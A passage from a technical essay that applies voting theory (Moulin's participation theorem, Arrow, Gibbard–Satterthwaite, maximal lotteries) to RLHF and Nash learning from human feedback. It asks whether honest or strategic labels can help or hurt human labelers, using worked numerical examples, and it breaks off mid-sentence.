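A smaller $\beta$ helps here, unlike in the examples with unequal counts. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives $B$ more than 99.9999% probability both before and after, so the harm is negligible. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the policy would produce only the Borda winner, and Aziz reports an earlier result that choosing at random among tied Borda winners satisfies strong participation.

*Power*, a family of lottery rules in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015), behaves similarly. It gives each outcome a probability proportional to a power $\ell$ of its total utility, much as a policy gives each response a weight of $e^{r}$ raised to the power $1/\beta$. A voter who joins can lower the probability of their own favorite, because their support for other outcomes counts too. But with $m$ outcomes, they get at least $m^{-1/(\ell+1)}$ of the expected utility they would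 get by abstaining. For three outcomes, this bound is 58% with $\ell=1$ and 90% with $\ell=10$.

The safe case also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Noothigattu and colleagues tested separability on random pairs of datasets with three options and equal counts, using the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic function with the normal distribution. Separability failed for about 1.5% of the pairs, and they note that this share grows with the number of options. Under Bradley–Terry it would never fail on such data, because the fitted order is the Borda order and wins add up when datasets merge. Fitting Thurstone–Mosteller doesn't equate actual and implied wins, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

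Finally, the proof assumes that each response's score can vary independently. Ge and colleagues proved that linear rewards can contradict a majority even when all counts are equal, so balanced sampling is no safeguard once responses share features. In the earlier linear example, which has three responses and only one label, the label "$a$ over $b$" violates participation as well as monotonicity. For a labeler who ranks the responses $a, b, c$, it lowers both the chance of getting the favorite and the chance of getting one of the top two. This labeler would have been better off silent under any utilities that fit the ranking.

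## Voting theorems on participation, and which apply to reward learning

Bradley–Terry scores can leave an honest labeler worse off, most easily when some pairs have far more reports than others. One response is to replace the Bradley–Terry fit with a better voting rule, but theorems about elections limit what a replacement can achieve. The best known of these theorems shows that a large family of rules that respect majorities cannot satisfy participation. Several proposed fixes for reward learning belong to that family.

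### Moulin's theorem

In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation once there are at least four options and 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues lowered the number of voters to 12. This is the minimum for four options, because they also found a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation with up to 11 voters.

In the basic step, suppose $x$ wins although $y$ beats $x$ by 5 votes, and $y$'s worst defeat is by 1. Add two voters who rank $x$ first and $y$ second. Participation requires $x$ to keep winning, since otherwise their voting would make their favorite lose. But their ballots turn any defeat of $y$ into a victory, and $y$ still beats $x$ by 3, so $y$ is now the Condorcet winner and must win. A Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation therefore could not have elected $x$ before the two voters were added. Holliday (2024) traces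 this argument to Moulin in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*.

The full proof combines such steps until every possible winner is ruled out. In what follows, *abcd* stands for a voter who ranks $a$ first and $d$ last. The proof starts with ten voters: two *abdc*, three *bdca*, three *cabd* and two *dcab*. Adding a voter can't replace the winner with an option that this voter ranks lower, and removing a voter can't replace it with one that this voter ranks higher. Suppose the rule elects $a$ or $b$ for these ten voters.

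| Change to the electorate | Winners that participation allows | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Add two *abcd* | $a$ or $b$ | none |
| If $a$ won: remove two *bdca*, add one *acdb* | $a$ | $c$ |
| If $b$ won: remove one *dcab* and two *cabd* | $b$ or $d$ | none |
| If $b$ still wins: add two *bacd* | $b$ | $a$ |
| If $d$ wins instead: remove one *abcd*, add three *dcba* | $d$ | $b$ |

Every branch ends with a Condorcet winner that the rule can't elect without violating participation. If the rule elects $c$ or $d$ at the start, the same argument works after swapping $a$ with $d$ and $b$ with $c$ throughout, because the swap leaves the ten starting voters unchanged. The electorate never exceeds 12 voters. Adding more options doesn't avoid the contradiction, since every voter can rank them at the bottom.

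Brandt and colleagues found their proof by translating the question into a logical formula and giving it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make such a formula true. The solver also produced the rule for 11 voters, a table with 1,204,215 entries. The table agrees in 99.8% of its entries with *maximin*, which elects the option whose worst pairwise result is least bad. Familiar rules violate participation with fewer voters. With four options, maximin does so at seven voters, however it breaks ties, and Kemeny's rule, which looks for the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, does so at four.

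### Three options, and a weaker promise

Moulin showed that with three options, maximin, a Condorcet-consistent rule, satisfies participation if ties are broken in a fixed order. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, prove that every Condorcet-consistent rule for three options that avoids the no-show paradox chooses among the maximin winners, provided that duplicating the whole electorate doesn't change its result. They also study *reinforcement*, which requires that an option elected by two separate electorates also win when the electorates merge. Reinforcement resembles the separability axiom that Bradley–Terry scores violate. Every Condorcet-consistent rule violates reinforcement, with as few as three options and eight voters.

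*Positive involvement* is weaker than participation. It requires only that if $x$ wins, adding a voter who ranks $x$ first can't make $x$ lose, so it protects only voters whose favorite is already winning. It also differs from monotonicity, which concerns changes to existing ballots. Maximin satisfies positive involvement for any number of options, so Moulin's theorem doesn't extend to it.

Condorcet consistency conflicts with positive involvement once a rule must also satisfy two more criteria: the Condorcet loser criterion, under which an option that loses to every other option never wins, and resolvability, under which one added voter can break a tie. Holliday (2024) proved this for rules that depend only on how majorities rank by size. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (Holliday, 2026) removes that restriction, with a proof that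 uses five candidates and at most 263 voters. Maximin avoids the conflict because it sometimes elects a Condorcet loser. Borda count satisfies all of these criteria except Condorcet consistency.

Like Borda, Bradley–Terry training satisfies positive involvement when ballots are complete and every pair has equally many reports. It can violate positive involvement when the counts are unequal. Suppose $x$ has beaten each of $w_1$ and $w_2$ by 501 to 500, $y$ has split two comparisons with each of them, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ have split 2,000 comparisons. Nobody has compared $x$ with $y$, and $x$ has a slightly higher score than the other responses. A new labeler ranks the responses $x,y,w_1,w_2$ and reports all six pairs. Now $y$ has four wins in seven comparisons and a score near 0.29, while $x$ stays close to zero. The labeler's complete, honest ballot has cost $x$ the lead, even though it ranked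 $x$ first. With $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference model, the policy's probability of choosing $x$ drops from about 25% to 5%.

### Whether labeling meets the premises

Moulin's theorem doesn't cover standard Bradley–Terry training, because that training isn't Condorcet-consistent. In the example with ten labelers, it ranked $b$ first even though $a$ was the Condorcet winner. Its participation failures come instead from partial ballots and uneven counts. A developer who switches to a Condorcet-consistent rule has to check whether the theorem's other premises hold.

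**Complete rankings.** The proof adds and removes voters who rank everything. Labelers sometimes do this, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's account of showing them between four and nine responses to rank. A rule that fails on complete rankings still fails if it also accepts partial ballots, because the electorates that cause the failure remain possible. Positive results carry over less easily, since a proof that a rule rewards complete ballots doesn't cover a labeler who can report only one pair.

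The theorem applies only when at least twelve people rank the same four responses to the same prompt. Xiao and colleagues say that each comparison usually has a single labeler, because a second would double the cost. The theorem is therefore more relevant to panels that collect many opinions about each prompt than to ordinary label collection.

The theorem applies to a fixed set of options, such as the responses that people compared for one prompt. It doesn't describe how a reward model extends its scores to new text, and that extension can cause additional failures.

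**The theorems allow any preferences.** If everyone's preferences are linear in the same features, some rankings may be impossible. With a single feature, only two rankings without ties can occur, and majority rule causes no problems. But four responses whose features are independent can be ranked in all 24 ways, and a reward model has thousands of features, so assuming linearity is unlikely to help much.

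The original theorem applies to rules that choose a single winner. Picking the highest-scoring response meets this condition, and a policy with a very small $\beta$ nearly does, because it produces that response almost every time. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that deliberately spreads its probability across several responses.

### Repairs that restore majority rule

Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF is Condorcet-consistent when every pair of responses is judged exactly once. Each observed win rate is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count is the number of opponents it beats. A Condorcet winner beats every opponent and therefore has the highest count. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice.

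Moulin's theorem doesn't apply under their assumption, because its proof adds voters and here no pair is left for a new voter to judge. Abstaining also breaks the assumption, because it leaves a pair without a label. Within this narrow setting, one honest label also does little harm at the top of the ranking. If only the pair $B$ and $C$ lacks a label and $A$ leads $B$, then $A$ has at least one more win than $B$, so the label "$B$ over $C$" can bring $B$ level with $A$ but can't put it ahead, as with equal counts.

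For pools with several labelers per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose *Copeland RLHF*. It replaces all the reports on a pair with one label for the majority's choice, then fits Bradley–Terry scores as usual. The scores rank the options as the Copeland rule does, by how many others each one beats by majority. This rule is Condorcet-consistent, so Moulin's theorem applies in full under any tie-breaking method.

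Three responses are enough to show the problem. Two labelers rank them $B,C,A$ and one ranks them $C,A,B$, so $B$ beats both rivals and comes first. Then two more labelers join, both ranking them $A,B,C$. Now $A$ beats $B$ by 3 to 2, $B$ beats $C$ by 4 to 1, and $C$ beats $A$ by 3 to 2, so all three scores are equal. With a uniform reference model, the policy gives each response a third of the probability, however small $\beta$ is. A policy with a small $\beta$ almost always produced $B$, the newcomers' second choice, before they joined, but it now produces $C$, their last choice, a third of the time. Joining leaves them worse off if they value $B$ more than the average of their values for $A$ and $C$.

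The rule that Ge and colleagues proposed for linear rewards also uses Copeland's counts. If the features permit every ranking, the rule elects the Condorcet winner and so also fails participation. Otherwise, it may be unable to rank the Condorcet winner first, and Moulin's proof does not apply without changes, though the rule could still fail participation.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) is a less obvious case. It trains a "leader" policy to give an answer that holds up well against a "follower" that sees the answer and tries to beat it. Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, the leader picks the response whose worst-case win rate is highest. This is the maximin rule, which fails participation with seven voters and four options. Moulin's theorem applies to this design because it gives a decisive answer even when majorities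 form a cycle.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Randomization offers a more promising escape. A *maximal lottery* is a random choice among options that no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. Kreweras first considered such lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). Let $M_{xy}$ be the number of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if

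$$\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,M_{xy}\,q(y)\ge 0\quad\text{for every lottery } q.$$

If a Condorcet winner exists, $p$ gives it all the probability. In a cycle, $p$ spreads the probability over several options.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model using the estimated chance that a person prefers one response to another, instead of a reward score. Two copies of the policy compete, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, neither copy can do better by changing alone. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random.

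An experiment compared RLHF with self-play training on Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons of three colors. Two fifths of the simulated population ranked the colors red, green, blue from best to worst, and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. The RLHF policy almost always answered red, as the Borda count predicts, while the self-play policy answered blue, the majority's favorite. When the simulated preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, RLHF settled on one arbitrary color, while self-play produced each color about a third of the time.

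Maura-Rivero and colleagues list participation among the advantages of maximal lotteries, but the kind of participation matters. Brandl and colleagues prove it for the criterion from the previous section, which compares lotteries by how often one gives a better result than the other. Let $\phi_i(p,q)$ be the chance that labeler $i$ prefers a draw from $p$ to a draw from $q$, minus the chance of the reverse. Summed over all labelers, it equals the expected margin in the definition above. Suppose labeler $i$ joins and the lottery changes from $p$ to $p'$. The enlarged group as a whole weakly prefers $p'$ to $p$, and the original group weakly prefers $p$ to $p'$. So $\phi_i(p',p)\ge 0$, and the newcomer isn't worse off by this criterion. The lottery that results from staying silent therefore can't stochastically dominate the one that results from a complete honest ballot.

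Brandl and colleagues also prove a converse. A rule that satisfies participation must maximize total welfare if its result stays the same when the electorate is duplicated or when people with exactly opposed preferences are added, and if each option wins for some possible single voter. Under their comparison criterion, this means choosing a maximal lottery.

Strong participation would protect the labeler under every utility function, but Brandt and colleagues prove that every randomized Condorcet-consistent rule violates it with four options and 12 voters. Maximal lotteries already violate it with three options and seven labelers. Suppose two labelers rank the responses $A,B,C$, two rank them $B,C,A$, and two rank them $C,A,B$. Each response beats one rival and loses to the other, both by 4 to 2. In a three-way cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the majority's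 lead between the other two. A seventh labeler ranks the responses $A,C,B$.

| What the seventh labeler reports | $A$ (favorite) | $C$ (second) | $B$ (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The complete ranking $A,C,B$ | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Only "$A$ over $B$" | 30.4% | 39.1% | 30.4% |
| Only "$C$ over $B$" | 17.6% | 41.2% | 41.2% |

The complete ballot lowers the chance of the labeler's favorite from 33% to 20% and lowers the chance of the last choice by the same amount. A draw from the new lottery is equally likely to be better or worse than a draw from the old one, so the ballot barely satisfies the version of participation that Brandl and colleagues prove.

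The third row is a failure of monotonicity, because a label favoring $A$ makes $A$ less likely. Increasing $A$'s lead over $B$ makes $B$ a weaker counter to $C$, which beats $A$. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, also classify maximal lotteries as not monotone. Holliday shows more generally that no randomized rule can meet both the Condorcet winner and loser criteria and also guarantee that an added voter who ranks $x$ first never lowers $x$'s probability from positive to zero, or from one to less than one.

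The last row, which describes the usual labeling task, is worse. Reporting only "$C$ over $B$" lowers both the chance of $A$ and the chance of $A$ or $C$, so silence dominates answering. The proof of participation fails here because $\phi_i$ covers all the labeler's preferences, but the procedure receives only one. Under Bradley–Terry with free scores, the method Nash learning is meant to replace, one honest label can't have this effect when there are only three responses, so Nash learning gives labelers less protection on this point.

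Such failures happen only when there is a cycle or a near tie. If one response beats every other by more than one report, a single label can't change the maximal lottery. Bradley–Terry has no comparable guarantee, since a label can change its scores even when the majorities stay the same.

Working systems also penalize departures from a reference model. Mathematically, the penalty acts like an extra participant with fixed preferences, so the participation proof for complete ballots still works if the penalty's weight stays constant when labelers' preferences are summed. Nash learning normally averages the preferences, so adding a labeler also slightly increases the penalty's weight relative to each labeler's, and the proof no longer applies exactly.

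### A method designed to be monotone

Kim and colleagues object that if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, both RLHF and Nash learning produce only the first unless a penalty prevents it. A *random dictatorship* picks a labeler at random and produces their favorite, so each response appears in proportion to the share of labelers who rank it first. But pairwise data don't determine those shares. Two labelers with the rankings $A,B,C$ and $C,B,A$ split 1–1 on every pair, and so do two labelers with the rankings $B,A,C$ and $C,A,B$. Only the second group includes someone whose favorite is $B$.

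The data do give an upper bound. Everyone who ranks $y$ first prefers it to its toughest rival, so the share of such people can't exceed $y$'s worst win rate,

$$u_y=\min_{z\ne y}P(y\succ z).$$

Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this bound, so $\pi(y)=u_y/\sum_z u_z$. If $w_y$ is the true share of people who rank $y$ first, then $\pi(y)$ is at least $w_y/\sum_z u_z$, so every group's favorite has a positive probability.

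Monotonicity follows because moving $y$ up on a ballot can only raise $y$'s win rates and lower those of its rivals. So $u_y$ can't fall, no other bound can rise, and $\pi(y)$ can't fall. In the cycle with six labelers, adding "$A$ over $B$" raises $A$ from 33.3% to 35%, whereas Nash learning lowered it.

The method cannot be Condorcet consistent, because a Condorcet winner would then take all the probability and leave none for people with another favorite. Kim and colleagues measured the resulting loss in win rate on rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people. Their policy beat a randomly chosen movie in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. They also offer a version with an adjustable setting that concentrates the probability on responses with high bounds. At the extreme setting, this version becomes maximin, and Moulin's theorem applies again.

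Monotonicity doesn't imply participation. Suppose 13 labelers rank three responses $A,C,B$, three rank them $C,A,B$, three rank them $B,A,C$, and one ranks them $C,B,A$. The bounds are 16/20 for $A$, 3/20 for $B$ and 4/20 for $C$, so $A$'s probability is 69.6%. A new labeler then honestly submits the complete ranking $A,B,C$. The bounds become 17/21, 4/21 and 4/21, and $A$'s probability drops to 68%. The ballot raised $A$'s share against both rivals, but it also raised $B$'s share against $C$, $B$'s toughest opponent, and $B$'s bound grew proportionally more. By the criterion of Brandl and colleagues, this labeler would have done slightly better by not voting. The loss is small here, but it means that Kim and colleagues' method lacks a guarantee that maximal lotteries have for complete ballots.

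### Arrow, Sen and Muller–Satterthwaite

Discussions of alignment often cite broader impossibility theorems. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) uses Kenneth Arrow's and Amartya Sen's theorems to argue that no democratic procedure can align a model with everyone's values. Both theorems are relevant to reward learning, but neither shows that an honest label can backfire.

Arrow considered rules that turn any collection of complete rankings into one collective ranking of three or more options. No such rule can respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one voter a dictator, and satisfy *independence of irrelevant alternatives* all at once. This last condition requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how people order those two. RLHF violates it. In the color example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, blue beats red by 3 to 2 when those are the only colors. Adding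 green, which nobody ranks first, puts red ahead, with 7 pairwise wins to blue's 6. They cite Brandl and Brandt's result that only maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions. Satisfying those conditions doesn't protect someone who submits a single label, as the table of the seventh labeler's reports shows.

Sen's theorem applies when at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options in a private matter, such as what they read. For some preferences, no choice respects both those rights and every unanimous preference. Pooled reward learning grants no such rights, because it counts everyone's reports alike. The theorem is relevant to a developer who wants to let users decide questions about their own lives, but it does not show whether a labeler gains by answering.

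The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem seems closer, since it concerns monotonicity. Under this theorem, a single-winner rule for three or more options must be a dictatorship if it accepts all rankings, lets every option win in some case, and is *Maskin monotonic*. That last condition is much stronger than ordinary monotonicity. It requires that if $x$ wins and ballots change without moving $x$ below any option it was above, $x$ still wins, even if voters reorder the other options.

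Among the ten labelers with complete ballots, $b$ led $a$ by 13 wins to 12. Suppose two of the three labelers with the ranking $b,c,a$ swap $c$ and $a$. Nobody has moved $b$ down, but $a$ now leads with 14 wins. So Borda count, and therefore the balanced Bradley–Terry fit, violates Maskin monotonicity even though it satisfies ordinary monotonicity. The theorem doesn't contradict the proof that free Bradley–Terry scores are monotone. It is mainly used to study false reports, where it is closely related to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

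### Which results carry over

| Theorem | Main premises | Does it carry over to reward learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Moulin, with Brandt and colleagues' bound: no participation | Condorcet-consistent rule, one winner, complete rankings, 4 options, 12 voters | Not to standard Bradley–Terry training. Yes to Copeland RLHF and to leader policies without a penalty, if enough people rank the same responses. |
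| Three options: only refinements of maximin satisfy participation | Condorcet-consistent rule, complete rankings, result unchanged by duplicating the electorate | Yes to Copeland RLHF, which fails even with three responses. |
| Holliday: no positive involvement | Condorcet winner and loser criteria, resolvability, complete rankings | Not to Bradley–Terry training, which can violate positive involvement for another reason: unequal counts. |
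| Brandt and colleagues: no strong participation for lotteries | Condorcet-consistent lottery, complete rankings, 4 options, 12 voters | Yes to Nash learning without a penalty. |
| Brandl and colleagues: maximal lotteries satisfy participation | Complete rankings, lotteries compared by which is more often better | Only for complete ballots. A single honest label can hurt under every utility function. |
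| Arrow | Complete rankings, one collective ranking, 3 options | Yes, and RLHF gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. It doesn't bear on participation. |
| Sen | At least two people with a final say over some pair | Not to pooled training, which gives nobody such a right. |
| Muller–Satterthwaite | One winner, all rankings allowed, 3 options, Maskin monotonicity | Yes for the top response from complete ballots, but it leaves ordinary monotonicity untouched. |

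## Strategyproofness: when a false label serves the labeler better

Participation requires that honest answers serve a labeler at least as well as silence, while strategyproofness requires that they serve the labeler at least as well as any set of false answers. A labeler who receives three pairs can answer them in eight ways, seven of which contain a lie. With twenty pairs, there are more than a million.

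For a single label in a large pool, the difference hardly matters. The label "$b$ over $c$" and its opposite shift the fitted scores in opposite directions, though not by the same amount. If both shifts are small and an honest label would leave the labeler worse off than staying silent, lying would leave them better off than staying silent, as in the earlier example where the lie kept $A$ first.

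One property can hold without the other when someone answers several questions, because honest answers can together help the labeler even though one of them does harm. Six of the ten labelers from the first section rank the responses $a,b,c$, three rank them $b,c,a$ and one ranks them $c,b,a$. Suppose one of the six considers what to report while the other nine answer every pair honestly. The table gives the resulting policy for $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference model.

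| What the labeler reports | $a$ (favorite) | $b$ (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 96% |
| All three pairs, honestly | 19% | 81% |
| Only the two pairs with $a$, honestly | 25% | 75% |
| The two pairs with $a$ honestly, and falsely "$c$ over $b$" | 50% | 50% |

The honest ballot is much better for the labeler than abstaining, so participation holds here. But the label "$b$ over $c$" helps $b$, the only serious rival of the labeler's favorite. Skipping that pair is better than answering it honestly, and lying about it is better still. The lie carries almost no risk, because the chance of $c$ stays below 0.02%. With $\beta=1$, the chance of $c$ would rise by 3.4 percentage points, and the lie would benefit only a labeler who values $b$ at less than 29% of the way from $c$ to $a$.

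### The Gibbard theorems

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that hardly any voting rule is free of this problem. Their theorem covers rules that accept every possible collection of complete rankings, choose a single winner, and can elect any of at least three options. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, which always elects the favorite of one fixed voter. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, and majority rule is then strategyproof because voting for your less preferred option can't help the other one win.

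So with three or more options, every rule of this kind except dictatorship is open to lies, including the Borda count and the balanced Bradley–Terry fit. The theorem doesn't establish how often a lie would help a labeler or how easily the labeler could recognize the opportunity.

A policy chooses at random, so the relevant theorem is Gibbard's second, published in 1977. It covers rules under which an honest ballot gives the voter at least as high an expected utility as any other ballot, for every utility function that fits their ranking. Gibbard proved that a rule can meet this condition only if it is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which is either *unilateral*, meaning it depends on only one voter's ballot, or *duple*, meaning it chooses between two fixed options. If the rule must also elect any option that everyone ranks first, only the random dictatorship from the previous section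 remains.

Without that extra requirement, some of these lotteries use more of the information in the ballots. One of them draws a pair of responses at random, then a labeler at random, and produces whichever of the two the labeler prefers. Each response then appears in proportion to its Borda total. For the ten labelers, that gives $a$ 12 chances in 30, $b$ 13 and $c$ 5. The lie "$c$ over $b$" would move one chance from $b$ to $c$ and leave $a$'s chances unchanged, so it would only hurt the labeler who told it. Reward learning with a small $\beta$ lacks this protection because it magnifies small leads, which makes it worthwhile to take a win away from $b$. The lottery's drawback is that it produces $c$ 17% of the time, even though nine of the ten labelers prefer $b$ to $c$.

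### One labeler against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models false reports in RLHF. Each of $k$ labelers has a reward linear in known features, with their own weights $\theta_i$, and receives a fixed list of $n$ comparisons. An honest labeler's answers are random draws from the Bradley–Terry probabilities for $\theta_i$, while a liar picks other weights and answers as if those were their own. A lie can therefore change how consistently a labeler's answers favor a kind of response, as well as which kind they favor. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can raise their expected reward by answering from false weights, whatever data the other labelers supply.

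Unlike ordinary RLHF, some methods keep track of who gave each label. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each labeler's reward separately, adds up the estimates and looks for the policy with the highest total after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

When a rule picks the response with the highest total reward, a labeler can gain by lying even if there are only two labelers. Suppose the first has weights $(1,0)$ and the second $(0,1)$. Response $a$ has features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and response $b$ has $(\tfrac34,0)$. If both labelers are honest, $a$ wins with a total reward of 1 against ¾ for $b$, and the first labeler gets ½. If the first labeler reports $(1,-1)$, pretending to dislike the second feature, $a$'s total drops to ½, so $b$ wins and the first labeler gets ¾ by their true weights. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of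 the worst-off labeler.

Another of their examples shows how much damage one lying labeler can do. In a version with eleven labelers, ten care only about the first feature, with weights $(0.1,0,0)$, and the eleventh cares only about the second, with weights $(0,1,0)$. Nobody cares about the third feature.

| | Features | Total if all are honest | Total if the eleventh reports $(0,0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
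| Response $a$ | $(0.990,\,0,\,0)$ | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Response $b$ | $(0,\,0.1,\,0.995)$ | 0.1 | 0.995 |

The eleventh labeler gets $b$ chosen by claiming to care about the third feature, and gains 0.1. Each of the other ten loses 0.099, and the true total falls by 90%. Replacing $b$'s 0.1 with a smaller number can bring the true total arbitrarily close to zero.

Limiting the size of the weights would not prevent this, because the false weight vector is no larger than the honest one. The lie works because the ten have weak preferences compared with the strongest that anyone may report. If the method rescaled each labeler's weights to length 1, $a$ would total 9.9 and the lie would fail. Rescaling doesn't always work, though, because in the example with two labelers the rescaled lie still puts $b$ ahead, by 0.53 to 0.50.

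### The lower bound and the theorem it needs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method falls short of the best achievable average reward by at least $(k-1)/k$ in the worst case, on a scale where a labeler's favorite response is worth 1. In that case the method reaches at most $1/k$ of the optimal welfare, or a tenth with ten labelers, and more data doesn't help.

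For methods that output a single response, the proof turns an election into a labeling problem. Each option becomes a response with its own feature, so the labelers' weights can express any ranking. A labeler's favorite has value 1, their second choice has value $1-\delta$ for a tiny $\delta$, and all other responses have values near 0. If the labeling method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule built from it, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities.

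The method either is a dictatorship or only ever picks from two fixed responses. In a dictatorship, suppose the dictator ranks $a_1$ first and $a_2$ second, while everyone else ranks $a_2$ first and $a_1$ last. The method picks $a_1$, with an average reward of about $1/k$, although $a_2$ would give nearly 1. A method limited to two responses does even worse when all the labelers consider both nearly worthless. No strategyproof method can improve on the dictatorship's worst case by much. If no reward is negative, a dictatorship always achieves at least $1/k$ on this scale, since the dictator alone contributes that much.

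Randomized methods need a different theorem, and the proof in the March 2025 preprint has a gap here. It cites a 1978 paper by Gibbard for the claim that every strategyproof random rule is a mixture of dictatorships and duples. Gibbard's 1977 theorem allows all unilateral rules, which include more than dictatorships. For example, a rule can draw a labeler at random and select their first or second choice with equal probability. No labeler can gain by lying under this rule, because they can do no better than listing their two favorites at the top.

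In the proof's test case, every labeler has a different favorite and the same second choice, worth $1-\delta$ to each of them. The rule with two choices produces that shared response half the time, so it achieves more than half of the optimal welfare instead of $1/k$. The bound holds for this rule in a harder test case, where each labeler has two favorites that no one else shares and ranks the shared response third, with all three worth almost 1. The rule then never produces the shared response and achieves only about $1/k$ of the optimal welfare.

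The construction in that repair attaches one set of utilities to each ranking, so it ensures honesty only for labelers with those utilities. The 1977 theorem requires honesty to be best for every utility function that fits the ranking. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes finding all strategyproof rules for voters who maximize expected utility as a long-standing open problem. The bound is secure for methods that pick one response, but for randomized methods it needs more argument than the preprint gives.

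### Why a median resists exaggeration

A method can resist false reports better if the problem has more structure. Suppose five labelers want answers of 50, 80, 100, 300 and 400 words, and each likes an answer less the further its length is from their ideal. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give 186 words, but the labeler who wants 300 can get exactly that by claiming to want 870. If the developer uses the median, honest reports give 100 words, and the result stays at 100 for any report of 100 or more from this labeler. Reporting less than 100 would only make the answers shorter. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the general result that median rules are strategyproof when preferences have a single peak along a line.

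Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the idea to the weights of a linear reward. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps.

1. Fit Bradley–Terry weights to each labeler's comparisons separately.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, large enough to contain the weights behind that labeler's answers with high probability. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.
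3. Take one set of weights from each region and compute the median feature by feature. Repeat this for every possible choice, which gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favorable of these medians, and output the policy with the highest score.

The last step keeps the policy from relying on features about which the labels contain little information.

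The guarantee rests on the strong assumption that the average feature values policies can reach form a *hyperrectangle*, a box in which the model can set each feature to any level in its range regardless of the others. If every feature ranges from −1 to 1, the best policy for a given median sets a feature to 1 where the median weight is positive and to −1 where it is negative, so only the sign of the median matters. A labeler who wants more of some feature already has what they want if the median is positive. If it is negative, most labelers have negative weights, and this labeler can't change that by reporting a different weight. Honesty would therefore be optimal if the method knew the reported weights exactly.

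Features of text rarely vary independently. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer. When features are linked, a labeler can manipulate the median even with perfect data. Suppose a model must choose between responses with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and three labelers have weights $(2,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(4,5)$. The medians of the two weights are 2 and 3, so the model picks the second response, which two of the three labelers prefer. If the first labeler reports $(5,1)$ instead, the medians become 4 and 3, and the model picks the first response, which that labeler prefers.

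Even with the box, the guarantee is only approximate, because noise can give an estimated weight the wrong sign. The expected gain from lying is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $d$ is the number of features. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some policy that the method could choose. Four times as many labels halve the bound, apart from changes in coverage. What remains is mostly a reason to exaggerate. A labeler with a weak positive weight may have a confidence region that extends below zero, and a stronger report moves it up. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this does no harm to welfare, since it protects a sign that was honest.

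Their bound on the loss of welfare has two parts. The first comes from using a median instead of a mean. It is proportional to $\sqrt{d\log(k/\delta)/k}$ and shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from estimation error and is proportional to $k/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms and holding the coverage and the number of features fixed. Going from 10 to 100 labelers therefore requires 100 times as many labels from each labeler to keep the second part constant.

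The first part also depends on how preferences are distributed. The preprint's proof assumes that weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and concludes that their median approaches their mean. That isn't true of skewed distributions. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +2, the mean is +0.2 and the median is −1, however many labelers there are. The algorithm would minimize a feature that the welfare-maximizing policy would maximize. A median resists exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, even when their strong feelings are real.

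### Decisions between two options

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favorable result, which covers a form of ordinary RLHF. In their model, an AI system makes many separate decisions between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, and a person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from each decision. Each person's report counts as a vote for one option in each decision. A rule turns the votes on that decision into a probability for each option, and an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely.

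Every such rule is strategyproof. Each vote affects only the decision it is cast on, and voting for the preferred side can't hurt there, so a labeler can't do better than voting honestly on every decision. Majority rule and random dictatorship are both rules of this kind. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because each decision has only two options.

The assumption of linear utility lets a single trained model carry out these rules. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the features of the two options in decision $z$, and $p_z$ the chance that the system picks the first. Compared with flipping a coin every time, a person with weights $\theta$ gains

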